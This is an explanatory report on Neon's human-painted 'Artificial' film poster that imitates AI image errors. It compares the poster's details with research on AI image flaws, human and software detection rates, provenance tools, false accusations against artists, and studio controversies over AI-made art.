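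The glossy default style is harder to explain. Exaggerating the influence of the request can make colours and contrast too strong, and developers probably also adjust their generators towards the polished pictures that users prefer. *AI-generated posters don't have to be horrible* (Hartnup, 2026) shows that users can get away from this default. Hartnup asked ChatGPT for a poster for an invented spring fair and told it to avoid pastel and airbrush effects, but the result still looked like the village posters Hartnup was tired of. When Hartnup told ChatGPT to treat that version as an example of what not to do, it produced a geometric, Bauhaus-style design.

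### A classification of AI errors

The guide sorts AI errors into five kinds, which Kamali and colleagues call anatomical, stylistic and functional problems, violations of physics, and sociocultural implausibilities.

| Kind | What it covers | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Hands, eyes, teeth, limbs and merged bodies | Extra fingers around a slice of pizza |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, film-like drama, excessive detail, parts that do not match | A runner who seems to come from another photograph |
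| Functional | Objects that merge or could not work, unfinished detail, bad lettering and logos | A staircase with no clear destination |
| Physical | Shadows, reflections, depth and perspective | A reflection with long sleeves on a man with short ones |
| Sociocultural | Unlikely or inappropriate scenes, breaches of custom, historical mistakes | Bathing suits at a funeral |

The functional group also includes a fault called prompt overfitting, in which a word from the request affects too much of the picture. A request for children in striped shirts produced striped wallpaper as well.

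Image generators make some kinds of errors much more often than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) labelled the errors in 218 pictures made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Anatomical, stylistic and functional errors each appeared in nearly a third of the pictures. Violations of physics appeared in only 20 pictures and sociocultural errors in 12. The team had kept the most realistic results and left out those that people most easily identified as AI-generated, so the proportions describe fairly convincing pictures from 2024, not everything generated that year.

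The classification also deals mainly with photorealistic pictures of people, while the poster is a painting of a man in a landscape. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice obvious faults in generated pictures, describes a kind of fault that is useful for judging a landscape: "a recognizable feature with the wrong identity for its subject".

### The poster's details, one by one

Any match between Thompson's details and real AI errors is an inference from descriptions of the picture, not his own account.

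The backpack is probably the closest imitation, since lettering and logos have their own section in the guide. The guide shows three generated sweatshirts that should all say "Northwestern". An older version of Stable Diffusion distorted the letters, a newer one left out the H, and Midjourney spelled the name correctly but in an unlikely font for a sweatshirt. Il Post's comparison with a hasty AI logo could mean that the letters on the backpack are nonsense or that they are readable but bland. Thompson was copying the older fault in the first case and something more recent in the second.

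**The road into the hillside.** *Genios* describes the road as blocked by a tunnel with a green hill. The guide includes several examples of similar errors, including stairs that emerge from the side of a building and a road that narrows sharply and then splits unnaturally. A real highway passes through a tunnel in the hills just north of the Golden Gate Bridge. An image generator trained on photographs of the area could plausibly draw the approach to the tunnel and then continue the grass across its mouth. This detail belongs with the functional errors or the errors of depth and perspective.

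Merging a snake with a branch is a believable functional error, because both are long, curved and rough. It also fits the phrase from *SalArt-VQA* about a feature with the wrong identity. But something has to lead a generator to draw snakes in the first place. A prompt for a wood full of snakes might well produce a few that grow out of the trees, just as the stripes spread to the wallpaper, but a prompt for a hiker above San Francisco Bay would more likely produce branches that join the trunk in the wrong place.

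Il Post's description of Garfield's face matches two kinds of error in the guide, which lists glossy eyes as anatomical errors and dramatic, overdetailed features as stylistic ones. The match is weak evidence of imitation, however, because the guide also includes a real 1988 fashion photograph of Kate Moss with very bright eyes. If Thompson did intend the face as an imitation, he was copying a style more than a mistake. Bos's description of the poster as feigning an AI aesthetic is broad enough to cover this.

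The footpath that leads into a hole under the tree resembles the guide's staircase with no clear destination, and a generator might leave a dark patch where it failed to render the end of the path. But a burrow under a tree is physically possible, and an ordinary illustrator might paint the same hole without thinking of AI.

The reports say only that the poster's plane is upside down. A typical AI error would instead affect the plane's parts, giving it a third wing or an engine that melts into the body. Photographs nearly always show planes upright, so a generator trained on them would probably draw one upright too, and may even have trouble drawing one upside down. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested image generators on difficult requests that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its own defeat. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 fully satisfied only 23% of them.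 Drawing an upside-down plane is a different task, but the result suggests that generators tend to produce the usual version of a scene even when the user asks for something else.

**The sunken bridge.** The same objection applies more strongly to the sunken bridge, which is one of the most photographed in the world. An image generator might add an extra tower or let a cable end in mid-air. A mistake in perspective could raise the waterline a little, but hardly enough to submerge the bridge. The closest example in the guide is an alligator in New York, which Kamali and colleagues list among unlikely scenarios.

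The face in the tree bark could be accidental, since image generators do add things that nobody requested. Abdoli and colleagues include such inventions in their list of faults, and the guide shows small background faces that look disturbing when enlarged. But the long nose makes an accident less likely, because real AI errors rarely produce a character as recognisable as Pinocchio.

The plane and the bridge fit best with violations of physics and unlikely scenarios, which were rare in the 2024 pictures. All four outlets noticed these two errors and the tree face, so Thompson, or whoever devised the joke, seems to have given the most prominent places to errors that image generators seldom make on their own.

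Another sign of this is Garfield's outstretched hand. The guide tells readers to check the hands first if they are visible, and extra fingers are the best-known AI error. Yet none of the reports mentions a fault in this hand. Unless the reporters overlooked one, Thompson left out the extra finger even though the hand gave him an obvious place for it.

### What image generators still get wrong in 2026

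The best image generators now make fewer obvious mistakes. In *Best AI Image Models 2026*, Rebules (2026) describes a comparison by thirteen production professionals and says that broken anatomy, gibberish text and miscounted objects are becoming less common among the top models. GPT Image 2 ranked above photographs overall, though it had no statistically clear advantage when evaluators compared the two directly. Rebules was writing for Everypixel, which sells AI image tools, but Vargas (2026), a journalist who tried three generators, also found in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* that the obvious failures were fading and that the newer flaws were "harder to laugh off".

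Developers have worked on the weaknesses that made older AI images easy to mock. When OpenAI introduced Images 2.0, it said that small text, icons and crowded compositions often break image models, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September, ten weeks before the poster, and promised more natural lighting and richer textures in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

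Image generators still make many errors on difficult requests. Abdoli and colleagues chose the 48 hardest descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 and gave each one to four generators. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, ranked first, but its 48 pictures contained 16 cases of garbled text and 12 of broken or fused shapes. Hunyuan ranked last, with 29 cases of garbled text and 27 of broken or fused shapes. AI models wrote the marking criteria and did the marking with no human check, and the model that did the marking came from the same family as the winner, so the large gap between the best and worst generators is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

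Hu and colleagues set a harder test of 801 requests, including 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passed only if it met every mandatory requirement. Nano Banana Pro passed 23.9% of the tasks that the marking system could score, and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9%. The low scores reflect the choice of requests, but OpenAI's models have improved, since its first GPT-Image model, from 2025, scored 5.2%. The marking is also better supported here, since it agreed with human judgements on 95.3% of 365 sampled questions.

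Results differ greatly by type of error. Nano Banana Pro passed 41.5% of the tasks on text but only 13.1% of those on physical consistency and 11.2% of those on space and perspective. Lettering has improved greatly but is far from perfect. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading systems get 83 to 87% of words right when a picture has several separate pieces of text, but still calls text the weakest area for nearly all models. A single word on a backpack should be much easier.

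Planning helps with text but not with space and perspective. When Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite each request before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture, the pass rate on text rose from 30.4% to 62.2%, but the rate on space and perspective fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. They also had GPT-6 Astra write a computer program to draw each picture. It passed 40.5% of all the tasks, the best result in the exam, but the pictures were less attractive. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the spatial weakness, saying the model can struggle with tasks that require a precise understanding of the physical world, such as origami instructions. A road that runs into a hillside is therefore more typical of current generators' errors than a garbled logo.

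These tests do not show how often ordinary requests go wrong, and Hu and colleagues say their scores do not represent performance on easy requests. But even a low error rate would produce many faulty images, because people make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one in a thousand had an obvious error, that would be about 3 million faulty images a week.

### Today's AI pictures or older ones?

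The poster mostly imitates AI errors as people remember them from a few years earlier, and it makes them larger and clearer. A faithful imitation of a good 2026 generator would have been a polished, rather generic picture with perhaps a flaw in the background, which would have left viewers little to find. The posters that irritated Hartnup in June 2026 were tolerable individually but became annoying because they all looked the same. When Hartnup asked ChatGPT about styles, it listed bunting, hand-drawn flowers and pastel colours as the usual features of posters for local events. None of the reports mentions any such features on the "Artificial" poster.

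Pictures with the older, cruder errors still appear, however. In August 2026, *AI is killing folk graphic design* (Foley, 2026) showed real restaurant menus with alien-looking AI food. Businesses may use cheap or outdated generators, or print the first result without checking it. Viewers in November 2026 could therefore have seen crude AI errors that same week, so Thompson did not have to rely on their memories of 2022.

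Even so, the food on those menus is badly formed, as objects in failed AI pictures usually are. The poster's plane and bridge are easy to recognise but in the wrong place, so they probably do not imitate any image generator, old or new. They are closer to caricature, showing what people imagine a machine without common sense would paint.

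## Can people tell an AI picture from a human one by looking?

People do only slightly better than guessing when they try to tell AI paintings and illustrations from human ones. Average scores for photographs range from 54% to 85%, and the choice of pictures and viewers probably explains much of that variation. The "Artificial" poster is a painting, so the results for paintings and illustrations are more relevant to it.

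### Photographs

Microsoft researchers ran one of the largest tests as an online game, the "Real or Not" quiz. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a week of play from August 2024, when about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements. Each game showed 15 pictures, one at a time, drawn from about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes.

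Only three pictures in the stock fooled more than four in five players, and all three were real photographs. The hardest showed American troops in Afghanistan, and only 12.6% of players judged it correctly. Its light and colours looked unnatural, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. The players had apparently learned what AI images tend to look like, and this photograph looked similar.

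Kamali and colleagues recorded better scores in their 2024 experiment, which also produced their count of AI errors. More than 50,000 people took part. In the main phase, with 450 AI images and 149 photographs, they judged 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs correctly. People recognised 72% of the AI images after a one-second look and 82% after 20 seconds. A longer look helped most when objects merged or could not work, which matters for a poster that many people see while scrolling on a phone.

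The participants were also too suspicious at first, calling 63% of the first pictures fake, but they became less so after seeing a few more. The AI images that the researchers picked by hand were harder to recognise than 84% of the unselected images from the same prompts. A studio that wanted to pass off an AI poster as human work would also choose the best of many attempts.

Results differ most among tests that use portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI models on the same faces, using human results from an earlier experiment, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). In that experiment, adults judged real faces and AI versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Kim, Kim and colleagues report that the 1,667 participants averaged 85%,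 with about 88% for those in their twenties and 66% for those in their sixties.

By contrast, the 165 people tested in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) averaged 54% accuracy. Pavão deliberately chose difficult photographs and convincing Midjourney pictures. Repeated attempts helped little, but instruction may help more. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment with faces in which accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59% after people studied typical flaws.

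Roca and colleagues expect people to do worse now than in their study, because image generators have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI content became harder to tell from real content during the previous year. But the 85% for portraits came from newer pictures than those in either of the big 2024 tests, so the decline is not uniform.

### Paintings and illustrations

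In autumn 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the largest test with artwork, which is also one of the older ones. He showed readers 50 pictures, from Renaissance panels to digital illustrations, and asked which ones a human had made. Humans had made 24 of them. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60%. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed the individual answers and found that people had called 58% of the AI pictures AI-made, but also 37% of the human ones.

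Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as garbled text and malformed hands. People who mainly looked for small errors still judged 61.9% of the pictures correctly, slightly more than the 59.3% scored by people who assumed that good or creative art was human. Self-described experts, who said art was their job or greatest passion, scored 66.9%.

People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human-made". The effect was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones, and six of the ten most popular favourites were AI pictures, so admiring a poster is no evidence that a human painted it. People may credit humans with what they like, or like what they believe a human made, and the data do not show which.

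Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make close counterparts of six historical paintings. They showed the pairs to 356 people, who picked out the AI picture 54.9% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between pairs. For Frans Hals's "The Merry Drinker", 86.2% chose correctly, but 67.4% mistook Grant Wood's "American Gothic" for the AI picture. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Wood painting's smooth surfaces, firm outlines and stiff, frontal figures match what people expect of AI art, although their test could not confirm this.

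Artistic training gave no dependable advantage. The 57 participants with professional training scored 52.6%, statistically no better than chance, while people with some training scored 58.4%. This result comes from too few professionals and only six pairs, so it does not refute the better result of Alexander's experts, but it is still a reason to be careful when an artist says a picture looks like AI.

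Pictures from an older generator, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, were not much easier to detect. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) found that 137 participants could pick the AI picture out of a pair only a little more often than chance. A separate group of 127, who did not know where the pictures came from, tended to prefer the AI ones. The AI pictures this group liked best were also the easiest for the first group to detect, so the same qualities may have made the pictures both appealing and recognizable as AI.

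### How much a suspicion proves

A single accuracy score combines two rates without showing either one. The hit rate is the share of AI pictures that people call AI-made, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human pictures that they call AI-made. Someone who calls every picture AI-made has a perfect hit rate but mislabels every human picture.

When people catch more AI pictures, they often wrongly flag more human ones too. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 161 people caught 54% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged 20% of the human ones. With landscapes, they caught 66% but wrongly flagged about 32%, so they were more suspicious of landscapes without being better at judging them.

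The rates from Alexander's test give a rough estimate of how often someone who suspects a poster is AI-made would be right. Suppose a website shows 1,000 film posters, 200 of them AI-made. The 200 is only an illustration, but the two percentages below are measured.

1. Viewers flag 58% of the 200 AI posters, which makes 116.
2. They also flag 37% of the 800 human posters, which makes 296.
3. Altogether they flag 412 posters.
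4. Only 116 of the 412, or 28%, are AI-made.

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged posters are human work, because there were four times as many human posters to be wrong about. The general formula is:

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

Here $p$ is the share of posters that are AI-made, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. Before anyone looks, each poster has a 20% chance of being AI-made. A flag raises that chance to 28%, and the lack of a flag lowers it to 14%. The result depends heavily on $p$. If half the posters were AI-made, 61% of the flagged ones would be AI-made, but that figure would fall to 8% if only one in twenty posters were.

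Asking more people does not necessarily give a more accurate answer. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, but people who share a wrong idea of what AI art looks like will make the same mistake. In the test by Huang and colleagues, 240 out of 356 people took "American Gothic", painted in 1930, for the AI picture, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

### Errors that anyone can paint

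A visible error is better evidence than a vague feeling, but only if it is much more common in AI posters than in human ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of AI posters and 2% of human posters contain an obvious error such as nonsense lettering. Among the same 1,000 posters, 60 AI posters and 16 human ones would have an error, so a poster with an error would have a 79% chance of being AI-made.

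If image generators improved until only 5% of AI posters had such an error, while jokes and ordinary slips raised the human share to 4%, the error would appear in 10 AI posters and 32 human ones. A poster with the error would then have only a 24% chance of being AI-made, barely more than the 20% chance before anyone looked. Better generators and human imitators both weaken the clue, even when the changes are fairly small.

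The errors in the plane and bridge on the "Artificial" poster look deliberate, but viewers can't tell from them whether the person who planned them painted the picture or generated it with AI. A lack of errors wouldn't settle the question either, since a studio can discard bad AI images or have someone repaint a hand.

### False accusations

Marvel had a public dispute over this kind of evidence almost two years before Neon's poster. On 4 February 2025 it released posters and a first trailer for "The Fantastic Four: First Steps". TheWrap's *Marvel Denies Using AI in ‘Fantastic Four’ Poster Following Social Media Backlash* reported that fans noticed people with four fingers and two women with the same face. Gizmodo's *New Fantastic Four Posters Were Not Created With AI, Marvel Says* identified a woman with a camera and a man with a blue flag as two of the people missing a finger.

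Marvel denied using AI the same day, but the Daily Dot's *‘Look at the 3-fingered man’* (2025) reported on 5 February that critics had become more insistent. The errors do not show that Marvel lied, because human artists can also hide a finger behind a camera or reuse a face when they fill in a background. Marvel's denial is not proof either, so outsiders who had only the finished poster could not tell whether AI was used.

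A dispute over whether a picture is AI-made can hurt a freelancer more than a large studio. Every video on Benn Jordan's YouTube channel in the last couple of years has drawn accusations of AI art within minutes, Jordan complains in *Not Everything is AI Art*, a blog post of 25 October 2026. One accusation was about a font. For a recent video, Jordan hired a comic-book illustrator called Steve to draw a scene from an audio recording. Viewers claimed that Steve had used AI, and Jordan decided not to credit him fully in case the claim damaged his reputation. Steve therefore lost some of the public recognition that an illustrator needs.

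Jordan also admits not noticing that a couple of licensed images in the videos were AI-made. Some of the accusers may therefore have been right about individual pictures. Someone who honestly denies using AI can still be wrong if the work includes material from other people.

The consequences can be much worse for artists who live on commissions. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 members of a Chinese online community in which people pay artists for anime-style pictures. The community has developed a kind of trial called an AI duidu, or drawing bet. An accuser and an artist each deposit money, often two or three times the price of a commission, with an intermediary. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, and experienced members vote on whether the disputed picture was AI-made.

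Accusers usually win. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist. Artists who lose can face blacklists, public warnings and the loss of commissions. One accused artist, whose bet had been cancelled without a verdict, reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case for insult. The votes do not establish how many accusations were false. One intermediary thought accusers won so often because people rarely challenged artists whose work looked sound. An honest artist who is accused has few ways to recover, and Shen and colleagues found that the community puts far more effort into punishing suspects than into restoring reputations.

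Suspicion also changes how artists work. Some keep archives of sketches and recordings in case they need them as evidence. During livestreams, some avoid ordinary corrections for fear that redrawing a line will look suspicious. A sudden change of style can also attract accusations, which discourages experimenting. In a passage mostly about writers, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and that newcomers are at greater risk because they have no recognisable style yet.

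### Detection software

Software can do much better than people under good conditions. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images. Kim and colleagues gave 19 general AI models the portrait test that people had taken. The best models available in June 2026 matched people in their twenties and thirties, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested about four weeks later, scored 92.8%.

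The models made different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits, but it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. Claude Opus 4.8 called more than two-thirds of the real ones AI-made, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judged almost every picture to be real. When the researchers repeated the test with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the pictures.

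Ordinary handling of a picture also makes it harder to detect as AI-generated. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested detectors on original files, copies sent online and re-digitised copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, caught 85% of the AI images in the original files, 71% after online transmission and 62% after re-digitisation. Kamali and colleagues cite tests in which cropping and compression left some specialised detectors hardly better than guessing. Detectors trained on pictures from one type of generator also tend to miss pictures from another.

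The last column of the table applies the measured rates to the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 posters are AI-made.

| Judge and test | Pictures | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AI share of flagged posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Chen and colleagues | Artwork | 58% | 37% | 28% |
| People, Roca and colleagues | Photographs | 63% | About 40% | 28% |
| People, Kamali and colleagues | Photographs | 76% | 26% | 42% |
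| People, Kim and colleagues | Portrait photographs | 85% | 14% | 60% |
| Microsoft's detector, Roca and colleagues | Photographs | Over 95% | Under 5% | Over 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Kim and colleagues | Portrait photographs | 87% | 1.5% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5, Kim and colleagues | Portrait photographs | 100% | 23% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Original files | 85% | 5% | 80% |
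| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same test | Re-digitised copies | 62% | 15% | 52% |

The false-alarm rate for players of Microsoft's quiz and both rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were calculated from published totals. Claude Fable 5 never missed an AI portrait, but at these rates nearly half of the posters it flagged as AI would be human-made.

Only the first row concerns artwork, so the others are at best a rough guide to how software would judge a painted poster. The "Artificial" poster might also confuse detectors in different ways. Software that searches for statistical traces of a generator would probably ignore the upside-down plane. A general AI model that cites details of the scene to explain its verdict could mistake the plane for a real AI error, as a person might.

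### Watermarks, signed files and sketches

A provenance record concerns how someone made a picture, so it avoids the problem of judging by appearance. Some image generators add a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture that software can read. Google's is called SynthID. Content Credentials are signed data that travel with the file and can list the program that produced the picture and later edits. The signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the list.

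Watermarks and Content Credentials are more useful for identifying AI pictures than for confirming that a person made one. Shen and colleagues point out that such systems mostly depend on marks that participating companies add. A valid mark from an image generator is strong evidence of AI, but a picture without one may come from a generator that adds none. Data stored in the file are also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without them. Roca and colleagues recommend both methods but did not test either, so their study gives no error rates to compare with those of the detectors.

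Signed data could help a human artist by showing that a file was made through hours of edits in a painting program. But an artist who copied a generated picture by hand from a second screen would also have a genuine record of painting, so the data could not rule out this kind of copying.

Sketches and layered working files have a similar weakness. Jordan published several stages of Steve's comic page and explained how the drawing became an animation, with separate layers for foreground and background. Members of the Chinese community used to accept layer files and recordings of the drawing process, but gradually came to trust them less as they became easier to fake, which is also a problem for Neon's making-of video.

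Badly made evidence can even increase suspicion. One member told Shen and colleagues about a layer file in which a highly finished detail had no underpainting. Another described a video that began with clean lines and no rough draft, which "does not match any normal drawing process". But artists do not all work the same way. If Thompson painted over a converted picture here, as he often does, his genuine working files might look suspicious to someone who expected a pencil sketch.

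The livestream is meant to get around forged files. The accuser reveals the subject only after the stream has started, which leaves little time to prepare an AI picture, and stricter versions use a second camera to film the artist's hands and desk. An artist can still cheat by using a reference picture outside the camera's view or having a stand-in draw. The livestream also tests the artist's skill rather than showing how the disputed picture was made. Thompson could presumably paint another upside-down plane in front of an audience, but that would prove very little about how he made the first. Participants thought the livestream worked best against people who clearly could not draw well enough.

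## Why would a distributor imitate AI and advertise human work?

Neon probably imitated AI to get people talking about a film on the AI business, and advertised human work because many film fans were already angry about AI in studio art. No report quotes the company confirming either motive. Apart from the label on the poster, its only reported comment is the caption on the making-of video, "Art Made by Humans", which does not explain why Neon imitated AI.

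### What Neon might have wanted

Reason Why, which covers marketing, gives the fullest list of possible aims but does not attribute them to anyone at Neon. It suggests that Neon wanted to attract attention, get people into cinemas, match the film's tone, and join the online conversation about AI. It also sees a message of trust, that human talent prevailed in making the film itself.

The label does not support that last inference. A poster by a human illustrator is not evidence of how Guadagnino's crew made the film, and Neon is not reported to have promised anything about the rest of the production.

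Neon may also have had Oscar voters in mind. It announced an awards campaign on the day it bought the film, and most Oscar voters make films for a living. AI was an issue in the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes. Advertising that celebrates a working illustrator could appeal to these voters, although this is a guess and no reporting supports it.

Using an image generator would also have saved Neon very little money, and the company would have risked looking hypocritical. Neon reportedly expected to spend around $20 million on marketing and distribution, and Thompson's fee, which has not been published, was presumably a tiny part of that. Making the work look like AI was a stranger decision than hiring a human, but it makes more sense given what had happened to other studios.

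### A24's "Civil War" posters

In April 2024 the distributor A24 promoted Alex Garland's film "Civil War" with pictures of landmarks in a ruined United States. PetaPixel's *A24 Criticized For Using AI-Generated Movie Posters for ‘Civil War’* (2024) describes a car with three doors in Miami and, on a lake, a giant swan that some people thought was meant to be a paddle boat. Uproxx's *The Backlash Is Real For ‘Civil War’* quotes annoyed filmgoers. One pointed out that the river does not run between Chicago's Marina City towers, and another asked why a gunboat was hunting a swan.

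A24 did not answer the critics online. An unnamed source close to the film told The Hollywood Reporter that the pictures were "AI images inspired by the movie" and continued the film's "big 'what if'" on social media. DesignRush attributes this explanation to an A24 spokesperson, but PetaPixel and The Drum's *Media pros respond to AI images from A24* (2024) both describe the source as anonymous, which is probably right.

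People objected that A24 should have paid artists and that the pictures showed scenes that were not in the film. Georgia O'Brien Perry, a public relations specialist, told The Drum that the pictures were "a huge misstep" for A24's reputation. The Drum's article also faulted A24 for not prominently disclosing that it had used AI. One critic quoted by DesignRush found the use of AI particularly ironic because "Civil War" is about photojournalists, whose work depends on pictures being real. Neon would have faced similar criticism if it had used AI to sell "Artificial".

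The dispute did not obviously hurt ticket sales. One commenter in Uproxx who had been undecided about the film now refused to see it. But "Civil War" stayed at the top of the box office in its second week, ahead of three new releases, and had earned $44.9 million by A24's estimate. It might have earned more without the posters, but any boycott was too small to push it out of first place.

A24's swan and Neon's upside-down plane are both large, obvious and absurd mistakes. A24's audience found the company's mistakes and laughed at it, while Neon had planned for people to find its errors. There is no evidence that Neon was parodying A24, which had turned down "Artificial" in June, but anyone working in film publicity in 2026 would probably have remembered the swan.

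### Three disputes in one month

Film fans objected to suspected AI pictures from three big productions in August 2026. On 11 August, Warner Bros. posted a behind-the-scenes video for "Supergirl" in which director Craig Gillespie shows actor Jason Momoa a mock-up of his character. Viewers thought the mock-up looked AI-generated, and the company made the video private. Comics Beat said the art might not be AI-made and predicted that removing the video would only attract more attention. Nobody from the film had commented by then.

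A week later, Marvel published a $50 book of concept art for "Spider-Man: Brand New Day". GeekTyrant's *SPIDER-MAN: BRAND NEW DAY Concept Art Sparks Backlash* reports that fans objected to "Big City, Little Spider", a New York street scene by Scott McInnes. A collector of art books noticed warped taxis and buildings, and others pointed out problems with the traffic lights and a deli sign.

The press disagreed about how much this proved. Parker (2026), in *Spider-Man: Brand New Day Concept Art Book Includes AI-Generated Image*, treated AI use as obvious and connected it to Disney's dismissal of more than 1,000 people in April. GeekTyrant stressed that nobody had confirmed it. The collector thought this was the only picture in the book that raised serious suspicion, and nobody alleged AI use in the finished film. One odd picture is weak evidence for Parker's theory that Marvel dismissed its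 concept artists to replace them with AI.

The most detailed reply came from a Reddit user, StingRe, who claimed to have laid out the book. In Gizmodo's *‘Spider-Man: Brand New Day’ Is Caught In a Tangled AI Web*, StingRe says there was no AI art in the book as far as they knew, and that Marvel's head of visual development, Ryan Meinerding, checked every page strictly. StingRe admitted that something could have slipped through, but suggested that an artist might instead have used an old Photoshop tool to remove a watermark between two taxis. The tool fills a gap with nearby parts of the picture, which could have merged the taxis. This is plausible, because the collector had spotted leftover stock-image watermarks in another picture in the book.

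Comic Basics' *'Spider-Man: Brand New Day' Art Book AI Backlash Gets a Response* (2026) reports a similar explanation, which also mentions "photobashing", or building a picture from pieces of photographs. It credits the explanation to the book's publisher but may be describing StingRe's comments. Gizmodo had found no statement from Disney or Meinerding.

Marvel's earlier denials made the dispute more awkward. Fans had accused the company of using AI in its "Fantastic Four" posters in 2025. That October, C.B. Cebulski, the editor-in-chief of Marvel's comics division, told a convention audience that "we've never used AI" and pointed out colleagues who regularly check its art, according to Comic Book Club's *Marvel EIC CB Cebulski On AI* (2025). Cebulski was speaking for the comics, not the films, but fans of both may not make that distinction.

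In the third case, "Masters of the Universe", a design studio admitted using AI. Chromatic Studio, which had designed costumes for the film, published its sketches for a character called King Randor. When someone asked on Instagram whether it had used AI, the studio replied that it did when AI sped up production, and added, "The design work is ours." One commenter called the sketches AI slop that somebody had painted over. Foley reports no answer from Amazon MGM, the studio behind the film, which had given up "Artificial" two months earlier.

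Foley has some sympathy for using AI in concept art, which is exploratory, because it could let artists try more ideas on work that will not appear on screen. But studios now publish these pictures in art books and making-of videos so that fans can admire the skill in them, and Foley asks what there is to admire if AI did much of the work. Neon's making-of video shows a named illustrator's work on the "Artificial" poster, which gives fans human skill to admire.

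Neon also avoided the delay that made the other disputes worse. A24 and Disney left anonymous or unofficial sources to explain, and Warner Bros. removed its video without explanation. Neon had a named artist and a film of the work ready almost immediately.

### From end credits to cardboard signs

Film-makers started advertising the absence of AI two years before Neon's poster. The end credits of the horror film "Heretic", from November 2024, include the line "No generative AI was used in the making of this film." A24, its distributor, had released the "Civil War" posters seven months earlier. A year after "Heretic", Vince Gilligan's television series "Pluribus" ended its credits with "This show was made by humans."

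The two lines sound alike, but the first is much stricter. It would be false if anyone on the production had used an image generator even once, whereas the second could still be true, because people who use AI tools are also human.

| Wording | Where it appeared | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "No generative AI was used in the making of this film" | End credits of "Heretic" | Any use of generative AI at any stage |
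| "This show was made by humans" | End credits of "Pluribus" | Hard to say, unless AI did nearly everything |
| "Art Made by Humans" | Caption on Neon's video | A poster mainly produced by an image generator |
| "We will not be using AI to create content" | A library's cardboard sign, 2026 | Any later AI-made post |

Neon's phrase, "Art Made by Humans", is shorter and funnier than the line in "Heretic", but it leaves more room for argument about what counts as human work. Chromatic Studio, which used AI but insisted that its designs were its own, could probably have put the same phrase on its King Randor sketches in good conscience.

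The library's sign was part of a trend among small organisations in the summer of 2026. *Businesses Go Viral for Making Signs Without AI* (Cox, 2026) describes it as a reaction to the many AI flyers that looked the same. A café posted photographs of someone holding handwritten sheets of paper, one of which praised the pancakes. A hair stylist drew a picture of a haircut. Some posts received tens of thousands of likes.

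Crude drawings, such as a wobbly pencil stick figure, look human-made without a label because few people would ask an image generator for one. The same month, a cinema's improvised drawing of Spider-Man went viral, and Foley (2026), in *Viral hand-drawn Spider-Man poster shows people are craving more originality*, asked whether it worked better than the official art. Thompson's poster, by contrast, is skilled work that imitates AI, so most people need the label or the video to know that a human made it.

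Larger advertisers also turned to human work before Christmas. Reason Why considers the "Artificial" poster part of a wider movement and reports that a significant number of 2026 Christmas campaigns used traditional methods, including ordinary filming, puppets, clay models and stop motion. On 18 November, the day before Neon released the poster, it also reported that the Cambridge Dictionary had chosen "human" as its word of the year.

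Neon was therefore following a fashion when it advertised human work. But the café and the Christmas advertisers tried to look as different from AI as possible, while Neon made human work that people could easily mistake for AI.

### Does a human-made label make a picture more valuable?

People usually think more highly of a picture when they believe a human made it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people only AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled as human-created or AI-created. People rated the paintings with the human label higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the pictures themselves could not explain the difference.

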